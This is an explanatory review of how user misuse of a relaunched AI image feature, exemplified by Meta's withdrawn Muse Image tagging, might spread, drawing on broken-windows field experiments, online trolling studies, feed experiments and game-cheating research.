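# How misuse of a deployed AI spreads through user communities after relaunch

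## What does it mean for misuse to spread after an AI feature is relaunched?

AI companies sometimes withdraw a feature because people misuse it or critics expect misuse, and some of these features later return. On 7 July 2026 Meta, the owner of Instagram, launched an image generator called Muse Image. It let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a new picture. The people pictured were not notified, and account holders who objected had to opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Three days after the launch, Meta removed the tagging function but kept the rest of Muse Image. The company wrote in an update to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that the feature had "missed the mark".

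Misuse here means use of an AI system that breaks the provider's rules or the law and harms others. By that definition, tagging a stranger to make a harmless picture was not misuse, since Meta's rules allowed it. Critics objected to the lack of consent and to what might follow. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) reported that SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, called the feature unwise because it encouraged people to make digital replicas of others without permission. Meta had told Axios that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Meta did not say how often users tried to make such images in those three days, or how often they succeeded.

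There is therefore no baseline, so outsiders could not tell whether misuse had risen or fallen if Meta restored the function. The problem extends beyond Meta and that week. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) discusses the Instagram tool alongside an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted a day.

### Forms of withdrawal and relaunch

A company can withdraw a feature by removing it entirely or by putting it behind a paywall. Removal, which Meta chose for tagging, ends both misuse and legitimate use of the feature, though users may turn to another company's tool for the same purpose. A paywall leaves the tool as capable as before but reduces the number of people who can reach it. It also ties each account to a payment, which makes anonymity harder. If casual users leave and determined misusers pay, total misuse falls but makes up a larger share of the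 remaining use.

A country block stops people in a particular country from using the feature. It may satisfy that country's regulator, but it does little to protect residents if someone abroad uploads their photographs. A filter lets everyone use the feature but refuses certain requests or outputs, so its value depends on how many harmful requests it lets through and how many harmless ones it refuses. Companies also combine these measures, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with the image editor of its chatbot Grok in early 2026.

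The return can also take several forms. If Meta were to restore tagging, it could switch the same function back on without changes. It could fix the function first, for instance by asking each account holder for permission, as the talent agency CAA demanded at the time. That would solve the consent problem, but a user could still make a defamatory picture of someone who had agreed to appear. Meta could also open the function only to a limited group, such as paying subscribers, with no later expansion. Or it could start with a few users and check for misuse before each expansion.

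Google describes its ordinary launches in roughly that last way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI developers disclose, quotes a statement from Google about its process. Google may start with internal tests, move on to trusted outside testers, and then open the product to a small portion of users. It may also phase the launch by country and language. Seven of the 13 developers in the index disclose the stages of their releases. A second advantage of a staged relaunch is that the company can compare the first users with those still waiting.

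### Return, copying and capability

When misuse rises after a relaunch, the people who misused the feature before may have come back, other users may have seen the results and copied them, or the company may have brought back a stronger tool, so that requests which used to fail or produce crude pictures now succeed. The rise alone fits all three explanations equally well, but only copying is contagion, in the sense that one person's misuse makes another person's misuse more likely.

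Misuse may rise after a relaunch because earlier misusers return, because people copy misuse they have seen, or because the tool is more capable. These causes should produce different patterns. Returning misusers should appear early, in accounts with a history of misuse. Copying takes time and depends on people seeing misuse, so it should produce first-time misusers, and more of them among people who saw misuse than among similar people who did not. A more capable tool should raise misuse in both groups.

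In practice, these explanations are hard to tell apart. A banned user who opens a new account looks like a newcomer. People who follow each other tend to have similar tastes, so two friends may misuse the same tool in the same week without either having influenced the other. News coverage of the scandal can attract people who never saw another user misuse the tool. The explanations also interact, because a better tool makes more striking pictures, which more people share, so an upgrade may start the copying.

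The right remedy depends on why the misuse is spreading. Closing old accounts does not stop newcomers from learning misuse from a public feed. Removing the pictures from the feed should slow copying, but it will not deter someone who knew what they wanted before the feature came back. If the cause is the tool's capability, the company has to change what the tool will produce.

### Misuse rate and misuse volume

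The misuse rate is the share of all uses, or of a sample of them, that are misuse. The misuse volume is the number of misuses in a period. They can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example of an image tool that returns with a better filter and many more users:

| | Week before withdrawal | Week after relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Images made | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Misuses | 20,000 | 50,000 |
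| Misuse rate | 2% | 1% |

The company can truthfully announce that it has halved the misuse rate, even though users now produce 30,000 more abusive images each week. The volume of misuse is the rate multiplied by total use, so it grows whenever use grows by a larger factor than the rate shrinks. Here, use grew fivefold while the rate halved, so the volume rose to two and a half times its earlier level.

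The rate of misuse is the better measure of how a filter performs on an average request, but the volume of misuse tracks harm more closely. Volume is still a rough measure of harm, because a picture that thousands of people see usually does more damage than one that stays on its maker's phone.

Neither figure measures what users see. Visible misuse, the part that other users can observe, may be a small and unrepresentative share of the total. Suppose that in the week after the relaunch people publicly post a tenth of the 50,000 abusive images but only 2% of the 4,950,000 harmless ones, because most of those interest only the people who made them. The public feed would hold 5,000 abusive images and 99,000 harmless ones. Someone scrolling through it would estimate a misuse rate near 5%, about five times the true figure. The error could be larger in a feed that shows popular posts first.

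### Two kinds of norm

That mistaken impression matters because people use others' behaviour as a guide to their own. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued that researchers had confused two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what people believe others in a setting actually do. It works as a shortcut, which the paper describes as "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of, and it works through the prospect of praise or sanction.

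People's beliefs about what others do and what others approve of usually agree, since people mostly do what others approve of. These beliefs can differ when an AI feature is misused. A user may be sure that most people disapprove of faked intimate pictures but also believe, from the feed, that a great many people make them.

The injunctive norm is what users think the people around them approve of, which can differ from the company's terms of use. In a group that applauds each new abusive picture, the norm favours misuse whatever the terms forbid. Withdrawing the feature may change users' beliefs about approval, because it shows publicly, and at some sacrifice to the company, that the company objects. Relaunching it unchanged may undo that effect if users conclude that the company has stopped minding.

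Cialdini and colleagues added that a norm influences behaviour mainly when something draws attention to it. In their field experiments on littering, people's behaviour shifted towards whichever kind of norm the researchers had made more prominent. If the same is true after a relaunch, a notice about the rules should have most effect while the user is reading it, and less once the user returns to a feed full of examples of misuse. This prediction is based on studies of littering and may not hold for AI features.

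### How researchers estimate the effect of a withdrawal

To know how a withdrawal or relaunch affected misuse, researchers need to know what misuse would have occurred without it. They can't observe that, so they estimate it. Most studies of closures and bans use one of three designs.

An interrupted time series tracks one measure before and after an event. If weekly reports of misuse run 100, 110 and 120 before the company adds a filter, continuing the trend would give 130 in the fourth week. If the actual number is 90, the estimated effect is a fall of 40. This estimate is valid only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else important happened at the same time. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI features. Companies tend to act at the height of a scandal, when misuse may be about to subside anyway as the novelty wears off, and the same scandal may bring press coverage, police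 attention or a new law in the same week.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. For example, a company might block a feature in country A and leave it open in country B. If monthly misuse then falls from 100 to 60 in A and from 80 to 70 in B, the estimated effect of the block is a fall of 30, which is the fall of 40 in A minus the fall of 10 that occurred in B without a block. This method assumes that misuse would have changed by the same amount in both countries had the company done nothing, which economists call parallel trends. The two countries need not start at the same level.

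The design also assumes that the block in A doesn't affect B. Displacement, the movement of a behaviour to another place, tool or time, breaks this assumption and can badly distort the estimate. Suppose that 10 of B's 70 cases come from people who used to misuse the feature in A. Without the block, B would have fallen by 20, to 60, and by parallel trends A would also have fallen by 20, to 80. The block therefore removed 20 cases from A and added 10 to B, for a net reduction of 10, a third of what the simple calculation gave.

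Synthetic control is useful when an event affects a single platform or community and no other closely resembles it. The researcher combines several unaffected series into a weighted average that tracks the affected one before the event. For example, a mix of 60% forum B and 40% forum C might reproduce two years of posting on forum A. If the mix is at 500 posts a week after a ban on A, and A is at 300, the estimated effect is a drop of 200 posts a week. This assumes that the mix would have kept tracking A without the ban, and that the ban did not affect B or C. A close match over a long period makes the first assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. Researchers often run the same procedure on communities that were not banned. If they find effects of about 200 there too, the result for A is weak evidence that the ban had an effect.

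These designs can show that a relaunch changed misuse, but by themselves they cannot show why. Even a well-estimated rise could consist entirely of old users coming back. To find evidence that users copied one another, researchers need to know who saw what before they acted.

### Why the evidence comes from streets and forums

Measuring the spread of misuse requires counts of misuse and total use before and after the relaunch. AI providers have these counts or could collect them, but they publish very little. Wan and colleagues found that no company in their index gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, so outsiders who count abusive outputs can't turn that count into a rate. On average, companies earned 25% of the available points for disclosing usage data. Partial exceptions include Anthropic, which has released findings from a million consumer conversations. xAI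 scored zero on both usage data and monitoring after release.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reaches a similar result from a review of more than 150 documents on 13 providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many AI products are built on. Providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but how common other kinds of misuse are "remains unknown". xAI is not among the 13, according to the list in Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

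Researchers have therefore studied settings where they can collect their own counts. On a street or in a car park, they can change some areas, leave others as they were, and observe everyone who passes. Because they also count the people who do nothing wrong, they can calculate the share who misbehave. Posts on a public forum such as Reddit carry a date and an account name, so outsiders can measure behaviour before and after a ban and follow the same accounts elsewhere on the site.

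The evidence from street experiments and forum posts applies imperfectly to AI misuse. Dropping a leaflet is a small offence with no particular victim, while a faked picture has a victim. Forum posts are public, but much AI misuse happens in private sessions that no other user sees, so there is less to copy. A relaunched AI tool may also be more capable than before, a change with no equivalent in a car park. The street experiments can therefore inform a judgement about copying, but not about how much of a rise in misuse comes from a more capable tool.

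## Does seeing one rule broken make people break others?

Most of the street experiments respond to an essay that James Q. Wilson and George Kelling published in *The Atlantic* in 1982. Wilson and Kelling argued that small signs of disorder lead to more disorder and eventually to serious crime, because "one unrepaired broken window is a signal that no one cares". New York based its 1990s campaign against graffiti and petty offences on this broken windows theory, and other cities followed. Researchers still disagree about whether the theory is true.

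*Disorder in the Neighborhood* (Lanfear, 2017) describes a direct and an indirect route from disorder to crime. On the direct route, someone who sees disorder concludes that nobody is likely to step in and becomes more willing to offend. On the indirect route, residents who see disorder grow afraid, keep to themselves and stop stepping in, which makes offending easier for everyone. Surveys have trouble testing either route, because crime and fear can also produce disorder. Experimenters avoid this problem by adding litter to a clean street. But an afternoon's litter won't make residents withdraw from public life, so the experiments mostly test the direct route.

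Seeing AI misuse could directly lead to more of it in two ways. A user who sees abusive pictures may make similar ones, the kind of copying that Cialdini and colleagues studied with litter. Or the user may become more willing to break other rules too. In that case, mild misuse in a public feed could encourage serious misuse in private sessions, and a provider that policed only the worst cases would leave part of their cause in place.

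### Six experiments in Groningen

For *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) ran six experiments in Groningen, in the Netherlands, to test whether rule-breaking spreads from one rule to another. In each experiment, passers-by saw or heard that other people had broken one rule, and then had a chance to break a different one. A hidden observer counted how many did. The researchers compared them with people who came to the same place, in the same weather and at the same time of day, when there was no sign that others had broken the first rule.

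| Place and visible (or audible) violation | What people could then do | Did it without the cue | Did it with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alley with parked bicycles: graffiti near a sign forbidding it | Litter | 33% | 69% |
| Car park: bicycles locked to a fence despite a sign | Trespass through a gap in the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Supermarket garage: trolleys left about despite a notice | Litter | 30% | 58% |
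| Bicycle shed near a station: sound of illegal firecrackers | Litter | 52% | 80% |
| Postbox: graffiti on the box | Steal an envelope showing €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Postbox: litter on the ground around it | Steal an envelope showing €5 | 13% | 25% |

In the littering experiments, the researchers attached flyers from an invented sportswear shop to people's handlebars or windscreens. The alley had no bins, so anyone who did not want to litter had to take the flyer with them.

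In the fence experiment, which had the neatest comparison, a temporary fence closed the main entrance to a car park but left a gap of about 50 centimetres. One sign directed people to take a 200-metre detour, and another prohibited locking bicycles to the fence. When four bicycles stood a metre from the fence, apparently unlocked, 27% of people stepped through the gap, compared with 82% when the researchers had locked the bicycles to the fence.

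The ban on graffiti came from custom, the ban on locking bicycles to the fence came from the police, and the ban on firecrackers in the weeks before New Year's Eve came from national law. The trolley notice comes closest to an AI provider's terms of use, since it was a private company's request with no penalty attached. Even so, littering nearly doubled among people who saw that others had ignored the notice.

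The paper's famous theft result rests on few people. 9 of 71 passers-by stole at the clean postbox, compared with 16 of 60 at the one with graffiti and 18 of 72 at the one with litter. Both comparisons use the same 71 people as the baseline, so if that group happened to be unusually honest, both effects would look too large.

### Why one violation might lead to another

Simple copying cannot explain these results. Graffiti is evidence that people spray walls, not that they drop flyers or steal envelopes.

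Keizer and colleagues explain the spread through competing goals. People want to behave appropriately, but they also want to feel comfortable right now and to gain or keep resources. When these goals conflict, weakening one gives the others more influence. Seeing that others have behaved inappropriately makes a person care a little less about behaving appropriately. The cyclist then drops the flyer because that is easiest, and the pedestrian pockets the envelope because it contains money. Keizer and colleagues call this the cross-norm inhibition effect. It implies that people will break whichever rule is inconvenient at that moment, whether or not they have seen anyone else break it.

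Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2014), in *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, prefer an explanation based on punishment. Few people know their chance of getting caught for a small offence, so they estimate it from their surroundings, and graffiti on a wall shows that nobody stopped the person who sprayed it. Keuschnigg and Wolbring add that people also repeat a violation they have seen because one more piece of rubbish makes little difference on ground that is already filthy. A user might likewise think that one more faked picture makes little difference in a feed full of them, even though it would matter to the person pictured.

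Keizer and colleagues argued against the punishment explanation on the grounds that the Groningen police generally tolerate littering but not theft, so litter around a postbox is poor evidence that a thief will go free. This is a good argument about the police, but it is weaker if thieves worry about other pedestrians, because they may well take litter as a sign that people around there don't intervene.

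The two explanations lead to different advice. If visible misuse makes users think they won't get caught, a provider could counteract it by publicising the accounts it closes. If visible misuse makes users care less about behaving well, they may need to see other users respecting the rules.

### Seeing someone put things right

Keizer and colleagues warned in 2008 that once disorder has spread, removing graffiti may no longer be enough. A company relaunching a feature after a scandal is in roughly the same position when users already know what others did with it. In *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2013) tested whether people behave better after seeing someone restore order than after finding a place clean.

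In the first experiment, a stamped letter lay near a postbox in Groningen. When rubbish bags stood illegally in the street, 10% of passers-by posted the letter, compared with 24% when the street was clean. In another experiment, people came across a fallen bicycle. Among those walking alone, 6% picked it up when the alley had rubbish bags in it and 20% when the alley was clean. The share rose to 34% if, just before entering the clean alley, they had seen a stranger drop an empty can and pick it up again.

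In the last experiment, an actor holding a bicycle dropped several oranges, as if by accident, in front of an approaching pedestrian. On a clean street, 40% of pedestrians helped to pick them up. If they had just seen someone drop a can and retrieve it, 64% helped. If they had passed someone who looked like a resident sweeping up litter, 82% helped. In the clean condition a second actor walked past without doing anything, so the presence of another person does not by itself explain the difference.

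Of the street experiments, this one is the closest to a relaunch, and it bears on whether a provider should remove old abusive pictures quietly or openly. But the researchers measured whether people helped pick up a stranger's oranges, and seeing a sweeper may affect helping and resisting the temptation to break a rule differently. The pedestrians also reached the oranges about 20 metres after the sweeper, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts for an hour, let alone until a user next opens an app. And the sweeper seemed to be an ordinary resident who had chosen to clean up, whereas users may react differently to a company that removes pictures because a regulator has threatened it.

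### Copying and stealing in Munich

Keuschnigg and Wolbring repeated two of the 2008 experiments in Munich and added one about jaywalking. In the littering experiment, they attached flyers to bicycles at two student dormitories. When the parking areas were clean, 35% of students threw the flyer on the ground. A week later, after the researchers had strewn the areas with rubbish bags, bottles and boxes, 54% did. Students saw litter and then littered themselves, so the result is evidence of copying, not of one broken rule leading people to break others. The researchers acknowledge that the order of the conditions is also a weakness. Some students who took the first flyer away may have lost patience with the second.

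The jaywalking experiment tested both kinds of cue. At four pedestrian crossings with no traffic coming, 18% of people crossed on red when nobody else did, compared with 45% of those who saw another pedestrian cross on red. The researchers also placed a rubbish bag, a cardboard box and a bottle beside the crossing, but this litter had no significant effect of its own on jaywalking. So people were more likely to break this rule when they saw someone else break it, while evidence of a different violation made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because only 29 people saw someone cross, and seeing someone cross also suggests that the road is safe.

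In their theft experiment, Keuschnigg and Wolbring left a letter with visible money inside on the ground in front of a postbox, and used two wrecked bicycles as the sign of disorder. Among the 540 people who noticed the letter, theft rose from 13% without the bicycles to 20% with them, while the share who posted the letter fell from 19% to 12%. When the envelope held €5, theft rose from 10% to 21%, close to the Groningen result. The bicycles made no difference when it held €100.

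The authors conclude that such cues affect behaviour only when little is at stake. They argue that someone tempted by €100 thinks about the real risk and ignores the surroundings. That would be reassuring about serious AI misuse, but the evidence is thin. The published totals imply that 13 of 90 people stole the €100 in each condition. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval around that zero difference extends about ten percentage points either way, and the effect with €5 was only eleven points. The true effects at the two amounts may therefore be similar.

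Their findings about neighbourhoods are also mixed. They expected disorder to matter more where residents trust and know one another, since it is more surprising there. Littering fitted this expectation, doubling from 24% to 48% at the close-knit dormitory and rising from 46% to 62% at the other. But theft showed a clear increase only in the district with weaker social ties. They offer an explanation for this reversal, but they would need new data to test it.

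### Lost letters in Seattle

Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach ran the envelope experiment on a much larger scale in *Disorder and Social Control*. Over several summers they left letters with a visible $5 note near postboxes in 20 Seattle census tracts and watched 3,481 people walk by. For about half of these people, the researchers had added litter and a board covered in graffiti.

The theft rate was the same on clean and littered pavements, with 28 people (1.6%) stealing the letter in each case. With only 56 thefts, the estimate is imprecise. Lanfear and colleagues' model is compatible with anything from a fall of about 45% to a rise of about 54% in the odds of stealing the letter rather than walking past it. A modest increase is therefore possible, but a doubling like the one in Groningen is implausible given these data.

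What did change was the number of people who did the decent thing. The share who posted the letter fell from 10.4% to 7.6%.

Lanfear showed in 2017 how a drop in the number of people posting letters can look like an increase in theft. In an earlier version of the data, with 2,786 people, most passers-by ignored the letter. There were 25 thefts on a clean pavement and 22 on a littered one. But among the people who picked up a letter, the share who stole it was 14% on the clean pavement and 22% on the littered one, because fewer people posted letters when there was litter. Leaving out people who ignored the letter does not explain the Groningen result, since Keizer and colleagues included such people in their count.

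The share of letters stolen rose from 14% to 22%, but this is a misleading measure of temptation. Each letter lay on the pavement until someone posted or stole it. If fewer people post letters, each one lies there longer and more are stolen, even if no passer-by has become more dishonest. In the full data, the share of picked-up letters that were stolen rose less, from 14% to 17%.

Something similar could happen with a relaunched AI feature. If users who see a lot of abuse in a feed stop reporting it, abusive pictures will stay up longer, and more people will see them and be able to copy them, even if the abuse has not directly tempted anyone. Nobody has tested this with an AI feature, and the Seattle team's attempt to extend the finding gave weak results. In 576 trials, an actor openly dropped litter near a bin while others watched. Bystanders objected in 13 trials with added disorder and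 13 without. They put the litter in the bin in 10 trials with disorder and 17 without, a difference in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

### Larger samples and disputed statistics

The Groningen team observed 666 people or groups in 2008. In *Revisiting Broken Windows*, Volker (2017) repeated and extended the team's 2008 and 2013 experiments, running 84 experiments with 12,528 people across 33 neighbourhoods. She found that the cues had smaller effects than the original work suggested, and that the size of the effects depended on the neighbourhood and the person.

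Volker's result deserves more weight than any of the single-city studies, because testing 33 neighbourhoods averages out many of the peculiarities that can affect a test in one alley. Effects also often shrink in larger replications, because striking results from small samples are more likely to get published, and some of those results are partly luck.

Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, had already criticized the methods and analysis of the Groningen studies. They also disputed a later claim by Keizer and colleagues that prohibition signs worsen the effect of a visible violation, and pointed to a very similar study that did not support it. Because the evidence conflicts, the claim is a poor reason for a provider to leave out a stern warning above a feed full of abuse, though the warning might do harm if the claim is true.

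For theft at the littered postbox, Keizer and colleagues report a chi-square value of 3.545 and a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual significance limit of 0.05. The standard two-sided p-value for that chi-square is about 0.06. They may have used a different test for the p-value, but a result whose significance depends on the choice of test is weak support for the claim that litter causes theft. The littering and trespassing results do not have this problem because their p-values are far below 0.05.

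The lack of randomisation is harder to fix. Researchers can't cover an alley in graffiti for one cyclist and clean it for the next, so they observe a run of people in one condition and then a run in the other. If a school class comes through during one of the runs, its behaviour looks like an effect of the graffiti. The observer can also usually see which condition is in force, which may influence how they record doubtful cases. In their reply, *Doing field studies*, Keizer and colleagues accepted that field experiments allow less randomisation and control than other designs. They argued that the remedy is to accumulate replications, including some with different settings and methods. This defence is reasonable, though replications since then have only partly supported the original findings.

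O'Brien, Farrell and Welsh reviewed hundreds of studies of how disorder affects residents. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How Broken Windows Do —and Do Not— Matter*, they report little support for the idea that neighbourhood disorder leads to crime. This is compatible with the littering results, since disorder may lead people to drop a flyer in a messy alley without leading those who live nearby to commit crimes. But it is strong evidence against Wilson and Kelling's larger claim that small violations grow into serious ones, and so against assuming that mild AI misuse will escalate if left alone.

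### Direction, size and conditions

Posting a lost letter is the one behaviour that researchers measured in a similar way in Groningen, Munich and Seattle, and disorder reduced it in all three:

| City | People or groups observed | Posted the letter, clean | Posted the letter, disorder | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen (Keizer and colleagues, 2013) | 283 | 24% | 10% | 58% |
| Munich (Keuschnigg and Wolbring) | 540 | 19% | 12% | 38% |
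| Seattle (Lanfear and colleagues) | 3,481 | 10.4% | 7.6% | 27% |

Helpful behaviour fell in every study, but by less in the larger samples. The cities and cues also differed, so sample size may not fully explain the smaller effect, but it is safer to expect a fall of a quarter to a third than one of more than half. The fall in helpful behaviour is better established than the increase in theft, because theft doubled in one city, rose by half in another and did not change in the largest of the three studies.

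There is also good evidence that people copy a minor violation when they see signs of it. In Munich, visible litter raised littering by 19 percentage points, in line with older work by Cialdini and colleagues. Seeing one minor rule broken probably also makes people more likely to break others, but by less than the 28 to 55 points found in Groningen, given Volker's results and the finding that litter in Munich did not increase jaywalking. This suggests that a feed of abusive pictures in a relaunched AI feature is more likely to lead users to make similar pictures than to break rules in general.

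All these effects occurred within moments of the cue and in the same place, where people could hardly miss the graffiti or litter. It takes online experiments to test whether seeing rule-breaking in a public feed has the same effect.

It is also unclear whether AI misuse counts as low or high stakes in Keuschnigg and Wolbring's sense, which depends on what the offender stands to gain or lose, not on the harm to the victim. Someone who fakes an intimate picture may do grave harm with a minute's effort and little fear of getting caught. For the offender, the effort and risk are closer to those of dropping a flyer than to those of stealing €100.

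## Does rule-breaking pass from user to user online?

In the street experiments, the researchers controlled who saw the litter, but online, people largely choose what they see by deciding whom to follow, which forums to read and which friends to play with. This makes it much harder to tell whether one user's rule-breaking caused another's.

### Copying, similarity and shared events

Friends may misuse a tool in the same week without influencing each other, because they have similar tastes or have read the same news. Researchers call the tendency of similar people to become friends homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and then both gain weight because of their injuries. Someone who knew only about the friendship and the weight gain might conclude that one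 student had influenced the other.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that data on who knows whom and who does what generally cannot establish whether people copy their contacts or were already similar to them, however large the dataset. To tell the two apart, researchers need strong assumptions about how the behaviour spreads or how fully they have measured the relevant traits.

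Influence also runs in both directions. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2024), in *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games*, describe two teammates with a pair of equations:

Y₁ = α₁ + βY₂ + ε₁

Y₂ = α₂ + βY₁ + ε₂

Here Y records whether a player uses toxic speech, such as harassment or hate speech, in a match. α is the player's usual tendency to do so, ε is everything peculiar to that match, and β is the effect of one player on the other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

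Y₂ = [β(α₁ + ε₁) + α₂ + ε₂] / (1 − β²)

The second player's speech therefore partly reflects the first player's bad evening, ε₁. A researcher who only correlated the two players' behaviour would mistake this effect for the second player's influence on the first.

Researchers can avoid these problems by controlling what each person sees, or by using situations in which chance decided it.

### What people write below abusive comments

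Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, controlled what people saw. They gave 667 paid online workers either an easy quiz or a very hard one, which put people in a worse mood, and then asked them to comment on an article about the 2016 US presidential primaries. Three comments already stood below the article. For half of the workers these were ordinary, and for the other half they were trolling, meaning offensive, irrelevant or meant to provoke. Two raters who did not know what each worker had seen then judged the new posts. The share they counted as trolling was:

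| | After the easy quiz | After the hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments above | 35% | 49% |
| Trolling comments above | 47% | 68% |

Seeing trolling raised the share of trolling comments by 12 points among people who took the easy quiz and by 19 points among those who took the hard one. The gap between these effects could be due to chance. The high starting level of 35% is weak evidence about real forums, because the definition of trolling included irrelevant remarks and the workers had to post something. The differences are more reliable because the workers did not choose which comments they saw.

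Cheng and colleagues also analysed 16.5 million posts from the comment sections of CNN.com. When none of the first four posts in a thread had drawn a complaint from other users, a fifth post by a newcomer drew one 2% of the time. The rate was 7% when one of the four had drawn a complaint and 49% when all four had. Much of that rise may come from the subject, since some articles anger more readers than others. The team therefore compared threads below the same article and found a smaller gap. Later posts drew complaints 9.6% of the time if the opening post had drawn one and 5.9% if it had not. Some of that remaining difference may come from people answering an insult rather than imitating it.

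### Removing abuse or answering it

If abusive comments encourage more of them, a provider could take them down or leave them up with a rebuke. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, compared these options in a German online forum that they built for the purpose. Each of 180 participants commented on nine pictures about topics such as refugees and feminism. The researchers randomly varied the earlier comments:

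| Earlier comments on each picture | Change in average hostility (9-point scale) | Clearly hostile comments written |
|---|---|---|
| Two friendly, two neutral, two hostile | (baseline) | 24 |
| Hostile comments removed | −0.39 | 4 |
| Hostile and neutral comments removed | −0.40 | 15 |
| Hostile comments left up with critical replies | −0.14 | 18 |

Removing the hostile comments reduced hostility, which fits the idea that people follow what others seem to do. Participants did not know about the removals, so fear of the moderators cannot explain the effect. Showing only friendly comments did not reduce average hostility further. One participant wrote seven of the 15 hostile comments in that group, so they are weak evidence of a backlash.

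The critical replies had no statistically significant effect, but answering abuse may still help. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.45 points to a rise of about 0.17, a range that includes the effect of removal. The forum also put replies at a disadvantage, because nobody could answer what the participants themselves wrote, so they had no reason to fear a rebuke. The evidence is firmer that quiet removal works, at least for the roughly ten minutes people spent in the forum.

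### How much does the feed matter?

Scrolling through a feed is different from writing directly below three insults. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied the feed of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly picked posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept the usual feed. Over a month, the first group saw 27% fewer toxic posts (here, posts attacking minorities) and shared 20% fewer.

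Some fall in sharing would have occurred even if the posts influenced nobody, because people can't share posts they never see. Users became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and those most interested in such posts went looking for them. The random feed also showed more toxic posts to people who had previously seen very few, about 13 a month instead of 10, but they did not share more of them. Using a model of users' choices, Kalra estimates that cutting exposure by 1% cuts toxic sharing by only 0.16%.

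The 0.16% estimate depends on the model, but the result for people who had seen few toxic posts comes directly from the experiment and is hard to reconcile with strong contagion. It is easier to reconcile with the results of Cheng and colleagues, because three extra posts spread over a month are a much weaker stimulus than three comments directly above the box where a person is about to type. Passing on a post also takes less effort than making one. For an AI feature, Kalra's results suggest that a cleaner public feed would do little to change users who already want abusive pictures.

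*Why people follow rules* reports a series of online experiments with 14,034 people. Rule-breaking was contagious but stayed moderate, even though the rule was arbitrary and breaking it hurt nobody.

### Posting the rules

Providers can also try to influence people before they break a rule. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, tested this with the volunteer moderators of r/science, a Reddit community that then had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, a program posted the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The moderators arranged not to see which discussions had the rules posted, so that they would judge all comments by the same standard.

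*A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, published in Pacific Standard, describes a message that listed the kinds of comment moderators would remove, such as jokes and abuse, and mentioned that there were 1,200 moderators. Without the message, 52.5% of first-time commenters' posts followed the rules. The message raised this share by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70%.

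Together, these effects could mean more work for moderators. Without the message, about 48 out of 100 newcomer comments would break the rules. With the message, there would be 170 comments instead of 100, and about 66 would break the rules. The number of rule-breaking comments would rise by more than a third, even though they would make up a smaller share of the total. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Matias (2016) estimated that the number of comments removed, counting those from both newcomers and regulars, rose by 36% in ordinary discussions.

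It isn't clear that the message changed anyone's behaviour. It may have attracted people who were going to follow the rules anyway, and the program could not observe those who read it and decided not to comment. If behaviour did change, it may be because the rules told people what the community approves of, which Matias treats as an injunctive norm, or because the mention of 1,200 moderators made people think rule-breakers would get caught.

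General appeals to good behaviour have a weaker record. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people entering a simulated social media feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, and some encouraged empathy or reflection. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The r/science message, by contrast, listed specific violations, warned of a specific consequence and appeared where people were about to write. A provider relaunching an AI feature would do better to copy those details than to greet users with a statement of values.

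### Watching cheaters and losing to them

Online games usually assign opponents by chance, which removes much of the problem that people tend to associate with others like them. Researchers can also study whether players start breaking rules because they have seen others do it or because they have suffered from it. Kim and Tsvetkova (2020), in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, examined 1.1 million matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a shooting game for up to 100 players. During the month they studied, the company banned 6,161 of nearly 2 million players for using forbidden software, such as programs that let them see through walls.

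Kim and Tsvetkova counted how often a player watched someone cheat, was killed by a cheater, or both, and then began cheating within seven days. Some of these sequences occur by coincidence. To find out how many, the researchers kept the course of each match but shuffled which players had been in which position 1,000 times, swapping cheaters only with cheaters and team members only with their own teammates. If the real matches contained more of these sequences than almost all the shuffled versions, coincidence was a poor explanation.

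Cheating spread to players who had both watched cheaters and lost to them, and the evidence was strongest for those who had done both more than once. Players who had only watched cheaters or only lost to them did not take up cheating more often than expected by chance. Kim and Tsvetkova suggest that players learn from watching that cheating is acceptable or goes unpunished, while losing to a cheater makes them angry enough to take it out on someone else.

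The method can't show how large the effect is. The researchers also had to estimate when each cheater started, and for about 70% of them they assumed it was two days before the ban. Errors in these dates could hide a weak effect of merely watching others cheat. An earlier experiment by Tsvetkova and Michael Macy, in which people could take resources from one another, found that victims became more likely to take from others but mere observers did not. Neither study found an effect of observation by itself, but their results differ on whether it strengthens the effect of being a victim.

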